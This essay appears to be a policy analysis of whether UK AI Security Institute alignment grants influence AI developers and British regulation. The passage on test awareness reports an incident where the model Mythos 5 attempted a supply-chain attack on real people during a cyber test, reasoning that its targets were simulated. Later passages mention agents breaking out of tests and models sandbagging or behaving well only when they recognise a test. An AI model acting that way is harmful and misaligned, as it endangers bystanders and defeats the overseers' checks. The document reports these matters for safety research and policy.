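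The study of photo geolocation has been available for longer and names the commercial models it tested. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was already refusing many requests to locate a photograph, presumably because OpenAI had considered the problem or had trained the model to be cautious in a way that happened to cover it. If later models from the same companies refused more of these requests, the study might deserve some credit, but more refusals from an OpenAI model could also continue the company's earlier work.

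Debate has the closest known link to a developer's staff. If Google used the prover-estimator method in training, that would be a success for the institute's research agenda but little evidence of the grants' influence, since Google DeepMind's researchers were working on the method before the grants.

Developers may have the most obvious need for the Tübingen project on test awareness. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. It attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. The researchers recreated the test in simulation, varied the situation, and examined the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were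 part of the simulation.

A tool that detects or suppresses such beliefs would therefore be useful to Anthropic, and probably to its competitors, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. But convincing a model that a situation is real might not stop it from attacking. Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Tübingen team could make its work more useful to developers by measuring separately whether a model thinks it is in a test and whether that belief changes what it does.

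That investigation also shows the advantage of testing over grants, because it identified a specific fault in one company's model. But testing before release requires access to the model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute lost this access for 17 days that autumn at the White House's request. Grant holders could continue working throughout, though a team whose method needed an unreleased model would have had no access to begin with. Grants and testing would be most useful together, with the institute using grant-funded methods in its own tests. Inspect, its open-source testing software, could spread those methods further because other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it.

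### Did co-funders behave differently?

OpenAI and Anthropic back the Alignment Project, while Google and Meta are not on UK AISI's list of supporters. If co-funding brought companies closer to the institute, one might expect OpenAI and Anthropic to treat it differently from the other two.

| Developer | Co-funder? | Dealings with the institute or government |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Gave evidence to MPs in October 2026; supports the AI Biosecurity Lab |
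| Anthropic | Yes | Gave evidence; supports the AI Biosecurity Lab; its chief executive spoke to the prime minister on 28 November |
| Google DeepMind | No | Gave evidence; signed a research agreement with the institute in 2025; its chair spoke to the prime minister on 28 November |
| Meta | No | Gave evidence |

The only clear difference is the biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic may have joined both projects because they wanted good relations with the British government. Google DeepMind has a formal research partnership with the AI Security Institute, which features it on its homepage. The partnership may bring their researchers into closer contact than funding outside grants would.

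Four companies are too few for this comparison to prove much. The companies also chose whether to join, and one that already valued the institute's advice would have been more likely to do so. If co-funders behaved better, the reason might be that existing attitude rather than the gift. Google DeepMind's absence from the list doesn't suggest that it is distant from British officials, because it is based in London and has plenty of other ways to work with them.

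The dates when the companies joined allow a slightly better comparison. Anthropic was a backer from July 2025, while OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026. If OpenAI began giving the institute models a month earlier than before, starting that spring, while Google's timing stayed the same, that would be some evidence that joining mattered, especially if Anthropic had made a similar change the previous autumn. To make this comparison, outsiders would need the institute's records of when it received each model and how much its staff could do with it.

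Some of the public evidence suggests that the tie is weak. The Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite on the White House's request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so co-funding evidently didn't protect the institute's access when the companies' own government objected, though it would be unreasonable to expect that from a contribution of this size. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a company can pay for independent research and still limit what independent researchers publish about its own models.

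### Something for a regulator to require

In its November report, *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but argued for legal powers. It wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy. The right-hand column below is inferred from the descriptions of the funded projects and the themes of the grant programmes.

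| Gap | What funded research might contribute |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Estimates of how often rare failures occur |
| No statutory powers for access to models | Nothing |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Ways to detect test awareness and to certify AI agents |
| Too few controls on training, internal use and containment | Rules for what an agent may remember between sessions |
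| No proof of safety required before release | Evidence for individual claims in a safety case |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Better methods of investigating incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Measurements that could trigger such a power |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Possibly Challenge Fund work on safeguards |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Investigations that help to establish fault |
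| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

Only Parliament can give a regulator powers. Research matters more once the regulator has a power and must decide what to ask for. Suppose a law said that a model must not help users build a weapon more than once in a million attempts. A company using ordinary random testing would need about three million independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that its model met this limit. It might argue, with some justification, that this was impractical when experts had to check each answer.

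Bei Jiang's funded project on rare failures could help here. If a statistical method could reliably estimate the failure rate from 20,000 well-chosen tests, the regulator could require those tests, specify how to calculate the result and have someone else repeat the calculation. The method would first need validation on models whose true failure rate was known, because a developer would have an incentive to choose the version that gave the lowest estimate. Ministers would still have to decide whether a failure rate of one in a million was acceptable.

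Funded research could also matter without appearing in a regulation. The committee suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that might need to be combined. Under a general duty like this, a court or regulator usually asks whether a company took reasonable precautions. A published method that is cheap and known to work makes it harder for a company to claim it could have done nothing more. British workplace safety law works roughly this way, requiring employers to do what is "reasonably practicable". A grant that made a precaution cheaper could therefore increase what the law required of every developer, including those unaware of the project.

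The main obstacle is that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company might delay its British launch rather than change its training for everyone. This is why the committee also wanted an international convention. It saw a commercial opportunity in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking other companies' systems. Even without a convention, a British firm might turn a funded method into a service that developers buy because their customers demand it.

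### The letter and the four principles

On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, warning him about the limits of current safety techniques. They also told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee. In one, according to Byrne's transcript, the directors wrote that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors remained "highly uncertain".

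The letter is a strong argument for alignment research, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to put that research into law soon. A regulator can't make companies use an adequate technique that nobody has invented. It can make them use the best one available, and it could forbid them to go beyond a certain point without an adequate one. The letter came only nine months after the institute announced its alignment grants, so it would be unfair to judge the grants by it.

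Burnham also proposed four principles for an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office calls the Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
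4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The first principle is close to the aims of the Alignment Project. In its research priorities, UK AISI asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. An international rule based on this principle would need an agreed way to tell whether a developer had succeeded, and the funded teams might provide part of that method.

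Governments could act on the second principle without new research, since a company already knows when one of its agents has broken out of a test. The third principle requires access and good methods. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which would solve part of the access problem. The experts would still need ways to detect a model that deliberately underperformed during training or behaved well only because it recognised a test. The fourth principle depends partly on safeguards against misuse, one of the Challenge Fund's subjects.

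None of these principles had legal force in early December. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also told the committee that some people at the AI companies had become worried about the pace of development and thought intervention was needed. That may make them easier to persuade, but they might disagree about the details. After the October hearing, Byrne had described "disarray" among the companies over safety rules and said senior officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

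Crediting a grant with influence here would require evidence that a funded result had made a particular rule more precise, cheaper to follow or easier to check. The principles are too general to provide that evidence, because any experienced official could have written them without reading a paper on debate. The institute's proposals for international standards should be more informative, because they may have to specify tests.

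### How small the money is

The Alignment Project's international fund totals £27 million (about $36 million), built up over seven months and meant to support some teams for two years. This equals about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to a securities filing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026).

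That makes it very unlikely that any developer changed its plans to win favour with the fund. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company spends on safety. Most revenue goes on other things, above all computing, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Safety spending is also hard to define. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be improving both its safety and its sales, and a company could count all, half or none of that engineer's salary as safety spending.

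A better comparison is with the number of people at a developer who work on the same questions. If a safety researcher at such a company costs $1 million a year, including computing, then $36 million over two years would pay for 18 of them. The $1 million is an assumption, and if the true cost is higher, the money would pay for fewer people. A team of 18 could make a difference at a frontier developer if its members worked closely with the people training the models. Sixty teams in eight countries will find it harder to influence a developer, though they can pursue more ideas and have no product to release.

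Cost isn't a reliable guide to a result's importance either. A mathematician can prove that a training method is unsafe for less than the price of a small experiment. One result in 60 might be enough for the grants to matter, if a developer noticed it.

### What medicine suggests about the delay

Public research has influenced powerful companies before. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how American public funding for medical research affects patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. This effect is hard to measure because governments often give more money to promising subjects, where companies would have made discoveries anyway. Counting patents in well-funded fields would therefore exaggerate the effect of the funding.

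Azoulay and colleagues got around this by using NIH's funding rules. Panels of scientists judge proposals by scientific field, such as cell biology, but separate institutes fund them by disease. Each institute funds the best-ranked proposals for its disease until its money runs out. Two similar lines of research can therefore receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise, for instance because one competed with stronger proposals on other subjects that year. They compared areas that had gained money by such accidents with areas that had missed out, then traced grants to papers, and papers to the company patents that cited them.

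An extra $10 million of public funding for medical research led to between two and three additional company patents, about half of which concerned a different disease from the one the money was for. At that rate, a fund the size of the Alignment Project would have produced perhaps seven to eleven patents.

A grant pays for experiments that may take years, and a company then has to build on the published result and apply for a patent. The patent might come a decade or more after the grant, and a drug based on it even later. The researchers could detect the effect partly because their grant data went back to 1980.

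In some ways AI developers could use public research much faster than industries that need clinical trials or new factories, since they can try a published training method within weeks. But the research also has less time to be useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, capabilities could spread from the leading developers to everyone else at least three times during a two-year grant. A safeguard finished at the end of the grant might still help with new models, but nobody could add it to every copy of the old ones.

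Drug companies also have stronger reasons than AI companies to look for public research. They depend on universities for much of the basic biology, and patents let them profit from what they develop. The leading AI companies are often ahead of universities in the relevant experiments, and a method that makes a model more honest may bring in little extra money. They would have more reason to use a funded method that also makes training cheaper, as Silverstein and Ganguli hope theirs will.

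The finding about other diseases probably applies best to these grants. If half of the benefit appears where the funder didn't expect it, a search limited to each project's stated aim will miss much of it. For example, Yonatan Kahn's work with simulated physics data might help a developer predict the performance of larger models without ever appearing in the safety section of a system card.

### Is it too early to judge?

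Most teams funded by the alignment grants had been working for less than ten months, so finding no visible uptake by a developer would be only weak evidence that the programme was failing. Suppose a successful programme would have a 10% chance of visible uptake in that time, and an unsuccessful one a 1% chance. Someone who initially thought success and failure equally likely, then searched thoroughly and found nothing, should still put the chance of success at about 48%. If a successful programme would have a 60% chance of visible uptake by the end of 2028, and an unsuccessful one still 1%, finding nothing then would reduce the estimate to about 29%. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones the later search would be much stronger evidence.

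The defence that the grants are too recent to judge doesn't cover all of them. The Systemic Safety Grants were due to finish in February 2026, so they have had longer to show results, though the institute aimed most of them at hospitals, regulators and other users of AI. Whether the defence applies to the Challenge Fund can't be assessed without a list of projects and their starting dates. There may also be few new alignment projects to judge later, since UK AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

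Waiting is also a bigger problem for the institute than for an ordinary research council. If its directors are right about the pace of AI, even a scientifically successful result that developers adopt in 2030 may come too late for the systems it was meant to make safer. The institute could learn more sooner by asking each team which developers have read its work, whether they have tried it, and if not, why. Hearing from an engineer that a method was too slow, or failed on a larger model, would be useful in 2027 even if it never led to a citation.
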